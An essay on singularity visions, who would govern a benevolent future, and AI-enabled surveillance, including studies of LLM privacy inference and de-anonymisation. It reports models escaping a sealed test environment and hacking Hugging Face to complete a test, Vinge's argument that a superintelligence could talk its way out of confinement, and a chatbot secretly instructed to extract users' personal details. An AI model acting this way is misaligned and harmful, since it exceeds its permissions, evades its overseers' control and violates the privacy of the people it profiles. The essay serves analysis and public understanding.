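# Benevolent and dystopian visions of the technological singularity, and the surveillance risks of an all-knowing AI

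## What is the technological singularity, and what would an "all-knowing" AI be?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines surpass human intelligence and technological change becomes too fast to predict or steer by ordinary means. Some people who expect one foresee a benevolent singularity, which would spread its benefits widely and leave people free, with a say in what happens. Others fear that the same machines would let whoever commands them watch and control everyone else. That fear usually involves an "all-knowing" AI, meaning a system that has access to most recorded information about people and can link, interpret and search it.

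The singularity and an "all-knowing" AI are separate ideas. A system that could look up anyone need not be smarter than people, and a machine could transform physics without holding any personal data. The two are connected because progress in AI makes records easier to read and cross-check, and because whoever has the strongest AI may well have the records too.

### Three meanings of one word

The oldest of the three main accounts comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The usual word today is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better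 machine, which could then design a better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. He also thought human survival depended on building it early.

The argument requires each improvement in a machine's intelligence to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of about the same size. If that average, *k*, is 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in total, counting itself, and then the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. Sceptics have long argued that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would push *k* down.

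Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, instead emphasized that people cannot foresee what would follow the singularity, because they would have to outguess minds better than their own. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would be a point "where our models must be discarded", and he compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

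The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with a third meaning. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period of change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. His evidence is a set of historical curves. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, which makes it about a thousand times faster after a century. On that basis, he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring some twenty thousand years' worth of progress at the pace of 2000. In his account, the growth stays finite and smooth, and looks like a rupture only to people who have not merged with their technology, as he expected most to do. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) summarised an October 2025 lecture in which he still put the date at 2045 and said that human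 intelligence, once merged with AI, would expand "a millionfold".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that the modest versions of these accounts of the singularity support one another, while the strong versions conflict. For example, extending a smooth curve to the year 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts both Vinge's claim that such forecasts are impossible and Good's intelligence explosion, in which progress would be faster than the curve predicts. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, writers have used the term "singularity" inconsistently, and researchers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) no longer use it much.

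Who would be in charge also depends on which meaning is used. If Kurzweil is right, there will be no clear line between human and machine, so "rule by the AI" would make much less sense, though the best-enhanced people could still rule. Vinge thought a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge included that condition when he quoted the passage, while Kurzweil's chapter ends the quotation just before it.

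### Where AI stands in late 2026

Two leaders of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have said that the singularity is already under way. Both men have a commercial interest in the technology. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman said so on a podcast in July 2026 and called it "hugely positive". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that the singularity had begun that year, in a speech he published in *Import AI 477* (2026). He quoted Vinge, but went on to defend the claim that AI is speeding up science as a whole, with examples from mathematics, drug discovery and laboratory robotics. That is a large claim, and it is closer to Kurzweil's meaning than to Vinge's wall.

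Better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the difference. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

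The number is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. A doubled pace also does not show that Good's *k* is above 1, since AI help could double the speed of research once without accelerating it further. Still, a partial version of the loop Good described in the abstract has now been measured inside a company, with people still involved. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low, and thought it plausible that those models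 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What "all-knowing" would mean

No machine will know everything, and the phrase "all-knowing AI" is useful only when divided into the four abilities it covers. A system could be strong in one of them and weak in another.

An all-knowing AI would first need access to data. Phones transmit their owners' locations, banks record what people buy, and message services store what they write. In 2013 Ira Hunt, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said the agency tried to "collect everything and hang on to it forever" because nobody can connect dots they do not have. The physicist and sociologist Dirk Helbing opened his essay *Google as God?* (2013) with Hunt's remarks and mentioned that Acxiom, a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal data, including to governments), reportedly sold detailed data on more than 500 million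 people. Access is always partial, however. Most of what people say at home and nearly all of what they think goes unrecorded. Existing records are spread across thousands of separate databases, some of them encrypted or held by rivals, and many records are out of date or wrong.

A location trace, a shopping history and an anonymous account each reveal little on their own, but linking them can identify a person and reveal a great deal about them. In principle, 33 yes-or-no facts are enough to pick out one person among eight billion if each fact splits the population in half independently of the rest, because 2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion. Real facts overlap, so real cases need more of them. Linking can also go wrong when two people share a name or a phone. The system merges their records, and every later conclusion about either person is then based on the mixed data.

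The third ability is inferring unrecorded facts, such as an illness or a political leaning, from recorded data. How well AI does this is an empirical question, but better models cannot eliminate error entirely because inferences are probabilistic, and errors accumulate as more traits are inferred. If a system gets each trait right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a profile of twenty traits is entirely correct only about 36% of the time. Some questions also have no answer yet, such as which candidate an undecided voter will choose.

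The last ability is to answer any question about anyone on demand. This may be the largest practical change, because people in an archive are protected when nobody has time to read it. Helbing expected information overload to blind many users of big data, but AI models that read and summarise text have weakened that protection considerably. However, a system can produce a fluent guess when the records hold nothing, and the official who asked may be unable to tell it from a true answer. Helbing had already complained that people could not judge the quality of the answers they got online, because the processing behind them was hidden.

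So "all-knowing" means something like "able to make plausible and often correct claims about nearly anyone". That is much less than omniscience, but it may be enough for many purposes of control.

### From knowledge to power

Helbing considered the idea that "omniscience is omnipotence" tempting but false as a way to run a society. The idea seems to follow from the premise that knowledge is power, and it suggests that whoever collects all the data in the world might hope to become almighty. One of his reasons for rejecting it is computational. The effort of finding the best arrangement for a complex system grows explosively with the system's size, and he pointed out that supercomputers could not even optimise a big city's traffic lights in real time. For example, three hundred junctions with two settings each allow about 10 to the power of 90 combinations, more than there are atoms in the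 observable universe.

This is a good argument against a central planner who wants the best outcome for everyone, though engineers often settle for solutions that are good but not optimal. It hardly applies to a ruler with a smaller aim, such as finding the forty people organising a strike, because that does not require optimising an economy.

Helbing wrote that someone who knows everything about us can always find an Achilles heel. His example was David Petraeus, the CIA director who resigned in 2012 over an affair that, in Helbing's view, had nothing to do with his duties. The example illustrates the central idea here, informational power, which is the ability to get others to act, or to stop them from acting, because one knows more about them than they know about oneself. This power depends on unequal knowledge. Two neighbours who know each other's secrets have little hold over each other,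 while an agency that can read a citizen's messages but keeps its own files closed has a great deal. It also requires a way to use the knowledge, such as a threat, a targeted message or a refused loan.

A watcher can sometimes control people without knowing what they are doing. In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a prison called the panopticon, in which the cells form a ring around a central tower. An inspector in the tower can see into every cell, while blinds hide the inspector from the prisoners. Prisoners cannot tell when they are being watched, so they have reason to behave as though they always are. This allows one inspector to discipline hundreds of people.

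An inspector in Bentham's panopticon can look into only one cell at a time, so the design relies on prisoners not knowing when they are being watched. An AI that reads every message as it arrives would not need to rely on this uncertainty. But people who believe such a system exists may still start avoiding lawful speech, reading or company, whether or not it works. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

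### Who would hold it

Helbing presented the case for giving in to such a system by asking why we should object to "a computer or company or government taking decisions for us" if it acts in our interest. He replied by asking who would decide how to use these tools. He added that people who always did what a super-intelligent institution thought right would be like children who never learn to decide for themselves. The computer, company and government in his question are also three quite different holders of informational power.

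A government can arrest people, and it can demand data from companies or buy it from brokers. In a functioning democracy, it answers to courts and voters, who can take that power away. A company cannot imprison people, but it can set prices, choose what people see and cut them off from services they depend on, and it often holds more recent data than the state does. A government may compel a company to hand over its data, though the company may try to refuse.

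The third possible holder is an AI acting on its own goals, without orders from a person. A small incident in July 2026 helps illustrate this. While OpenAI was testing two of its models, they escaped a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, as reported by ABC News, the models had identified the company as a possible source of material they needed to complete the test. The models were pursuing a goal that people had set, so this falls short of an AI acting on its own goals, but nobody at OpenAI had ordered the break-in.

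The AI case needs to be kept separate from the other two because the remedies differ. Making an AI perfectly obedient would remove the danger that it rules in its own right, but not the danger that the people it obeys misuse it. It might even make that misuse worse, since human police and clerks sometimes refuse orders and the AI would not.

Any of the three might in theory end up with no rival left. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be democratic, tyrannical or an AI. The term is neutral, since a singleton could in principle confine itself to keeping the peace. The danger is that it could prevent any challenge to its position, so a bad one might never end. An all-knowing AI would be an obvious tool for spotting challengers early.

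There are other possibilities besides benevolent and dystopian futures. Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come, if hardware stopped improving or minds proved too hard to build. He also listed the physical extinction of the human race as "one possibility". The usual worry today is that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might kill people because they stood in its way. Vinge doubted that anyone could lock such a machine up. He compared it to being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Given years of your own time, you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. At that ratio, a year of thought would take the machine about 32 seconds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read METR's findings as a sign that AI might be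 improving itself without human help within a year. He thought such a rapid change would be likely to kill everyone, though it might go well. This is one writer's judgement, not something METR's figures measure. The fear of extinction still matters to the debate over surveillance, because people who fear extinction most may accept a great deal of surveillance to prevent it, while those more afraid of permanent tyranny will see the surveillance itself as the danger.

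## What would a benevolent singularity look like, and who would decide?

People who hope for a benevolent singularity mostly agree that it would bring cures for most diseases, much longer lives and enough wealth to end poverty. They disagree about who would run such a world, and few of them discuss how much its rulers would know about everyone else.

### Visions from people who build AI

Kurzweil expects people to gain by merging with their machines. In the critical essay *Whose Singularity?*, Andrew Davis (2021) writes that Kurzweil and like-minded futurists envision tiny robots in the brain that would connect it to the cloud, deliver emails and photographs straight to it, and back up a person's thoughts and memories. Ageing and eventually death would become avoidable. Kurzweil also expects cheap automated manufacturing and freely shared designs to make most goods nearly free. Nobody in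 particular rules this world, but whoever makes the implants and runs the network would have a great deal of power. A stored copy of someone's memories would also reveal more about them than any record kept before.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a more detailed forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He rejects the idea that this AI would transform the world within days, because growing cells and running clinical trials take time. But he thinks that in five to ten years it could, among other things, defeat most diseases and treat or cure most mental illness.

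He is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000, to China's current level in five to ten years. At that rate, output per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would need the full decade, or longer if its population kept growing.

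In Amodei's future, a coalition of democracies holds power. He sees no strong reason to think AI inherently favours democracy, and he expects it to give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants democracies to get ahead in AI by securing their supply of chips and blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to them. They would use this lead to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to countries that support their strategy. If this works, he thinks it could produce an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep their advantage.

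Amodei discusses surveillance mainly as a tool of autocrats. In his vision, people living under them would get AI services that their governments could not monitor. But he also hopes for an AI that helps every citizen claim what the government owes them. Such an assistant would have to know the citizen's income, health and family circumstances, and somebody would have to decide who else could see that information.

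Altman (2025) describes a milder transition in *The Gentle Singularity*. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, as automated data centres push the price of intelligence towards that of electricity. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich so quickly that it could consider policies it could never afford before. Most people would still love their families and swim in lakes, and some would connect their brains to computers.

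Altman wants developers to solve the alignment problem first, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Until then, the developers would hold it. Users would eventually have a lot of freedom within broad bounds chosen by society. Altman says the conversation about those bounds should start soon, but he does not explain how society would choose them.

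He also calls the technology "a brain for the world" and says it will be "extremely personalized". An assistant becomes personal by learning about its user, and Altman gives an example of how that can go wrong. He writes that social media algorithms clearly understand people's short-term preferences and exploit them to keep people scrolling against their long-term ones. This is a form of informational power, and a superintelligent assistant could have far more of it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the essay's reassuring tone because he thinks things will not be fine by default.

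### Three of Tegmark's futures

The physicist Max Tegmark describes about a dozen possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017) and invites readers to choose among them. Three of them offer similar comforts under very different rulers.

In the egalitarian utopia, people give up private property. Anyone may copy the design of any product, robots make the goods at almost no cost, and everybody receives an income high enough to live on without working. People stay in charge, and the arrangement doesn't require central surveillance. However, nothing stops somebody from building a superintelligence, which could end the arrangement.

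The libertarian utopia relies on property rights. Ordinary humans, enhanced humans and intelligent machines live side by side and respect one another's rights. Land becomes extremely valuable because robots can make almost everything else, so someone with a small plot can lease part of it to the machines and live comfortably on the rent. People without property have no such protection. Even owners are at risk, because property rights don't stop a much cleverer machine from working out which offer a person will accept, and it could use that knowledge to trick them into signing their land away.

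In the third future, a superintelligent AI is a benevolent dictator. It studies human behaviour, brains and genes to find out what makes people flourish, and divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life. A religious person might live in a sector that enforces the rules of their faith, while someone else might move between a sector for learning and one for pleasure. Disease, poverty and crime are gone. In every sector, the AI forbids people to harm others, make weapons, build a rival superintelligence or evade its surveillance. Tegmark imagines that many residents would still be dissatisfied. Some resent the surveillance, others find their lives hollow, and none has any part in shaping humanity's future.

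The dictator can keep everyone safe because it sees everything, whereas people in the egalitarian utopia avoid surveillance but lose that protection. Some proposals fall between the two, such as AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", which would hold back dangerous technology while society matures.

### Asking what humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004) did not think programmers had any right to pick one of these worlds for everyone else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposed that a superintelligence should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, and act on that.

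Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for that box. Giving him box A would honour his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, which holds the diamond.

To extrapolate a person's volition, the AI predicts what they would want if they knew more, had more time and ability to think, and were more the person they wish they were. With more knowledge, Fred would ask for box B. With more thought, he would notice simpler ways to get what he wants. To illustrate the third condition, suppose Fred plans to kill a man called Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI would then leave the murder out of Fred's volition. The AI also models people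 growing and arguing together, since nobody forms their values alone.

The AI does this for everyone and looks for wishes that agree. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, because a strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. He also wanted the AI to discount predictions that were uncertain, self-contradictory or very remote from what people think today, and to be slower to impose things than to prevent them. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, he wrote, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. Later in the essay he had second thoughts about these weighting rules and said the starting design might do without them.

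The AI's rule could be temporary. It would first work out what humanity wants in its place, which could be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would call a programmer or shut itself down. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. He thought the programmers could keep the power to shut the AI down, but not the power to direct it.

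He argued that the scheme is fair to people who disagree. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared making a terrible mistake. Neither he nor they would want the other to write in their own beliefs, so he thought the best advice they could give each other was to extrapolate everyone's volition. He later developed the point in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, comparing the two sides to scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree that experiments should settle it.

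The comparison is only partly convincing, because people with different values may still disagree when they know all the facts, whereas physicists expect the same experiment to give them the same answer. Yudkowsky accepts that such disagreement is likely on some questions. By the time of the Arbital account, he also considered the scheme far too hard for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligence and suggested starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks.

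### Whose wishes, and how would the AI learn them?

Yudkowsky would give equal weight to the wishes of everyone now alive, which he argues is the simplest line to draw. If living people would want to protect animals or honour the dead after thinking it over, their extrapolated wishes will include that.

A reader replied on Arbital that the line is much less obvious than it looks. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The reader added that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. If the aim is to stop people from fighting over the AI, taking power from those best placed to fight over it seems counterproductive.

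Equal weights create another problem if most people are selfish. A majority might vote for a world in which they have rights but are allowed to own and hurt artificial people. In response, Yudkowsky suggested giving those who contributed to the project a yes-or-no vote on the result, weighted by their contribution. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives a veto to the people who built and paid for the machine, even though the scheme was supposed to give them no special standing.

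The method of combining wishes can also fail. Bostrom proposed a model in which rival views bargain, and a lottery makes one of them dictator if the talks break down. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants others to suffer. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. An ordinary person's expected outcome from the lottery is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The other 99% would do better to give up the entire future in return for a promise of no harm. Yudkowsky agreed in a note added in 2023, and wrote that anyone who could miss this point, perhaps including himself, was not smart enough to carry out the scheme.

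Whether people's wishes would converge is an open question. Yudkowsky hoped they would, because many disagreements come from factual mistakes and because hatreds tend to cancel out. Two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, he wrote, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up. He also accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent. He would have the AI stop other machines from turning people into paperclips but leave people alone where they disagree, as they do about pizza toppings. That is harder to defend on a question such as whether parents may redesign their children's minds, because doing nothing lets one side go ahead.

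Other critics distrust the idea of an AI going beyond present morality. The computer scientist Ernest Davis said he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out its own. Yudkowsky answers that we may be doing something as bad as slavery without noticing. Both fears are reasonable, and which is greater depends on how much one trusts an AI to tell moral progress from error.

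The scheme also requires the AI to know each person better than any police force has ever known its citizens. Yudkowsky had in mind "a detailed model of each individual mind", and thought the AI might use a complete readout of a person's brain. It would need to know, for example, that Fred hates Steve, hides this from himself, and would be ashamed if he saw it clearly. Such models would also give the AI nearly perfect informational power, since it could predict which threat or argument would move each person.

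Yudkowsky thought a rough statistical picture might be enough. It might allow the AI to say with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, even if it could not predict any one of them. That would protect privacy better, but it would also make it harder to claim that each person's own wishes had counted. The AI would still have to predict people to find out whether they objected to a machine predicting them, though Yudkowsky pointed out that it would stop if it found that they did.

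The scheme would give everyone's predicted wishes great influence, but living people would have little opportunity to argue with the result. Yudkowsky warned against believing a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests, because humans enjoy meddling and are bad at predicting what others would want. He did not think the same caution applied to a superintelligence, and guessed that it would harm people by arguing with them or explaining its reasoning, so their objections might go unanswered.

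### A say and a share today

Frontier developers have tried simpler ways of asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about a thousand Americans to help write rules for an AI model. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model checks its own answers against. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers then selected statements with support across different groups of voters, turned them into principles and trained a model on them.

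The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well as the standard one on language and math tests, and showed less social bias on a benchmark covering nine categories, including age and disability. This is good evidence that a company can put public views into a model without making it less useful.

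It is much weaker evidence that the public can control a company. The participants were all American, although people everywhere use such models. The list left out statements that divided them, including opposing ones about whether the common good or individual liberty should come first, and public input matters most on those questions. Anthropic chose the question and the method, and was free to ignore the answer. Amodei mentions early work of this kind as one way AI could help citizens find common ground, and calls his ideas for improving democracy "somewhat vague".

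Proposals for sharing the profits from AI are more precise. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. In their example, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company whose profits reached 2% of world output would give away a little over a tenth of them, or about $240 billion a year if world output is about $115 trillion.

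Companies would sign a contract to share very large profits before anyone knew which of them would earn them. Signing would cost little at that stage because any one company is unlikely to make that much. But a company that later succeeded could reinvest its income and so report little profit, and one that earned 2% of world output might be powerful enough to escape the contract. The recipients would also have no vote on the gifts they depended on.

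A universal basic income paid by governments would give people a firmer claim, but Amodei suspects it will be only a small part of the solution. He also speculates about an economy run by AI systems that hand out resources by judging what to reward in people, based ultimately on human values. He warns that all such solutions have many possible problems. One is that AI systems would have to watch what people do in order to reward them for it, so everyone might be rich but permanently assessed.

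### The critics' case

Davis thinks that hopeful and fearful accounts of AI both make the mistake of treating technology as a force that develops by itself. In his view, people build it for their own purposes, and the story of the singularity hides those purposes. The companies that pursue general AI also run the phones, platforms and data collection that people need for ordinary life. They earn money by controlling that information and spend it on more AI, which makes people more dependent. He concludes that the business corporation is becoming a sovereign, an authority with the last word over how people live and no duty to answer to them. He wants people to ask the builders, "For whose benefit? Who even asked you to put on this show?"

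Parts of his argument have not lasted well. In 2021 he considered general AI distant and speculative, which is hard to maintain now that METR has measured AI speeding up research at a frontier developer. His claim that a desire for immortality drives the whole project is difficult to test. He also feared that companies might escape the reach of governments by moving to floating cities, which has not happened. But his question about who asked for this does not depend on those claims, and it becomes more urgent if the technology works.

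*How AI Fails Us* (2021), by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, makes the related complaint that the goal of building machines that outperform people tends to concentrate power and decisions in "an engineering elite". The paper favors using technology to support human cooperation instead. Divya Siddarth later co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, so the experiment with Anthropic was partly a critic's attempt to show that an alternative was possible.

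Other critics doubt that AI will set the pace of change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI as akin to a separate species. They compared it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without controlling it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the technology's abilities do. They want serious institutional reform and more work on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

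Kapoor and his colleagues cite Amodei's prediction of a century of progress in a few years as an example of technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome any obstacles to such progress. This is somewhat unfair to him. Amodei lists obstacles including slow experiments, missing data, laws and people's habits, and he expects only about half of AI's health benefits to reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. He thinks intelligence will increasingly make it possible to work around these obstacles, while Kapoor and his colleagues expect institutions to continue to determine the speed of progress.

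If they are right, societies will have more time to notice mistakes, and decisions will be spread across thousands of hospitals, courts and parliaments. But surveillance could still build up quickly, even if institutions change slowly. A hospital has to change how its staff work before it benefits from a new AI system, whereas an agency that already holds a large archive may need only a better way to search it.

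### Four tests for a benevolent singularity

These visions and objections suggest four tests. First, nearly everyone should benefit and have a claim to their share that does not depend on the goodwill of a ruler or company. Second, people should be able to change decisions, not merely have an AI predict their wishes or a company collect their opinions. Third, some part of people's lives and thoughts should be off limits to governments, companies and AI unless there is good reason and independent oversight. Fourth, people should be able to reverse mistakes, including the mistake of putting the wrong people or the wrong machine in charge.

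Yudkowsky gives the best argument for the last of these. He preferred starting with a collective decision to giving each individual separate wishes, because humanity could later move from the collective arrangement to the individual one, but not back. He did not want people to spend eternity wishing the programmers had done something differently. The same caution applies to any arrangement that could become extremely hard to change.

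The tests also depend on one another. Amodei writes that repressive governments survive by keeping people from realising how many others share their discontent, and that dissidents would benefit from an AI adviser their rulers could not block or censor. But using one would be dangerous if the rulers could listen in. Without a private sphere, people who want to have their say or correct a mistake may never find each other.

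Tegmark's benevolent dictator easily delivers the benefits, since nobody is poor or ill, but it does badly on everything else. Residents can choose a sector, and each sector can make some of its own laws, but nobody may change the global rules or hide from the AI. People could correct a mistake only by replacing the dictator, which the bans on weapons, rival superintelligences and unwatched meetings prevent. Such a wise ruler would probably correct errors in how it pursued its goal, but if the goal itself were slightly wrong, it would see nothing to correct.

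Amodei's coalition of democracies does somewhat better. The benefits would be enormous, but the coalition would offer them in exchange for support, so a poor country's access to medicine could depend on its foreign policy. Only citizens of the member states could vote for the governments that set the terms for everyone else. Privacy would depend on the democracies restraining themselves, and their lead in AI would give them better surveillance tools than any autocracy had.

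Unlike the dictator's subjects, citizens of the coalition's member countries could use elections to reverse mistakes. But the coalition's lasting superiority, which Amodei sees as protection, would also leave no outside power able to resist it. If a leading member stopped holding fair elections, its new rulers would inherit the strongest AI in the world, even though people might keep receiving the medicines as before.

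## How much could an AI learn about a whole population, and at what cost?

Until recently, governments could collect far more records than they could read. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that the US National Security Agency spent billions of dollars on the mass data collection that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, but could show Congress only that the system had helped to catch a single $8,500 donation to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. Ball, a journalist who reported on Snowden's documents, argues that AI has removed the obstacle of reading so many records, and that all-pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone".

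He is largely right about what AI can learn by reading. Experiments since 2023 show that language models can infer unstated facts about people and identify some anonymous writers, for a few dollars or less per person. Cheap AI only partly solves the harder problems of getting the records, telling a suspect from an innocent person, and predicting what somebody will do next.

### Inferring what people leave out

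People give away more in writing than they mean to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, recognised the hook turn as a traffic manoeuvre particular to Melbourne and named the city. Language models can do this because they learn from text full of associations between places, jobs, ages and ways of talking. One clue only makes some guesses more likely than others, but a model can combine clues from hundreds of comments.

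To measure this ability, the researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from forums where people tend to mention personal details. They spent about 112 hours labeling each person with up to eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Then they gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (62.5%, from only 40 cases). The researchers estimated that the model cost 1/100 as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

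The labels were the researchers' own judgements, so the 85.5% measures agreement with a careful reader, who could also be wrong. The researchers kept only the 1,066 labels they felt fairly sure of, about two per person out of a possible eight, so most people had no label for most attributes. The 85.5% therefore does not measure how accurate a complete profile of a random Reddit user would be.

Removing the obvious clues gave limited protection. When the researchers used a commercial tool to remove names, places, dates and numbers from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. It could still infer location from slang and local habits. The researchers also simulated a friendly chatbot that was secretly instructed to find out each user's age, sex and home. The simulated users were told not to reveal these facts, but over 224 conversations the chatbot got 59% of them right.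 Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, and many people now confide in them every day.

### Putting a name to an anonymous account

De-anonymisation means finding the real person behind a pseudonymous account or a record with the name removed. A language model infers a person's work, region, interests and past from their posts, searches for known people who roughly fit, and then compares the few best candidates in detail. If none stands out, it can return no match.

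Researchers can check whether an AI has correctly identified an anonymous person only if they already know who that person is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) therefore started with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to work out who the users were. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, one attempt on each of 330 million Americans would cost between $330 million and $1.3 billion, although a great many of them have written too little in public for the method to work.

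A second experiment worked in the opposite direction, starting with 987 known people on LinkedIn and looking for their accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When set so that 99% of its matches were right, the system found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical method, first used to identify people in anonymised Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Being among more candidates protects people only a little. At a looser setting, with 90% of matches right, the share found fell from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. Extending the trend gives about 45% among a million and 27% among a hundred million, though the last figure assumes the trend holds for a group more than a thousand times larger than the largest tested.

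People are harder to identify when they reveal less. Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments in one Reddit film community with their comments in others. They succeeded for only 3% of those who had mentioned a single film in both places, compared with 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

People who advertise their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than people with something to hide. The researchers accept that this may inflate the share of people they found, but argue that the rate of wrong matches should be similar in harder cases. In a test on Reddit histories, they report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would find at least 9% of the accounts that did, and 90% of the matches it made would be right.

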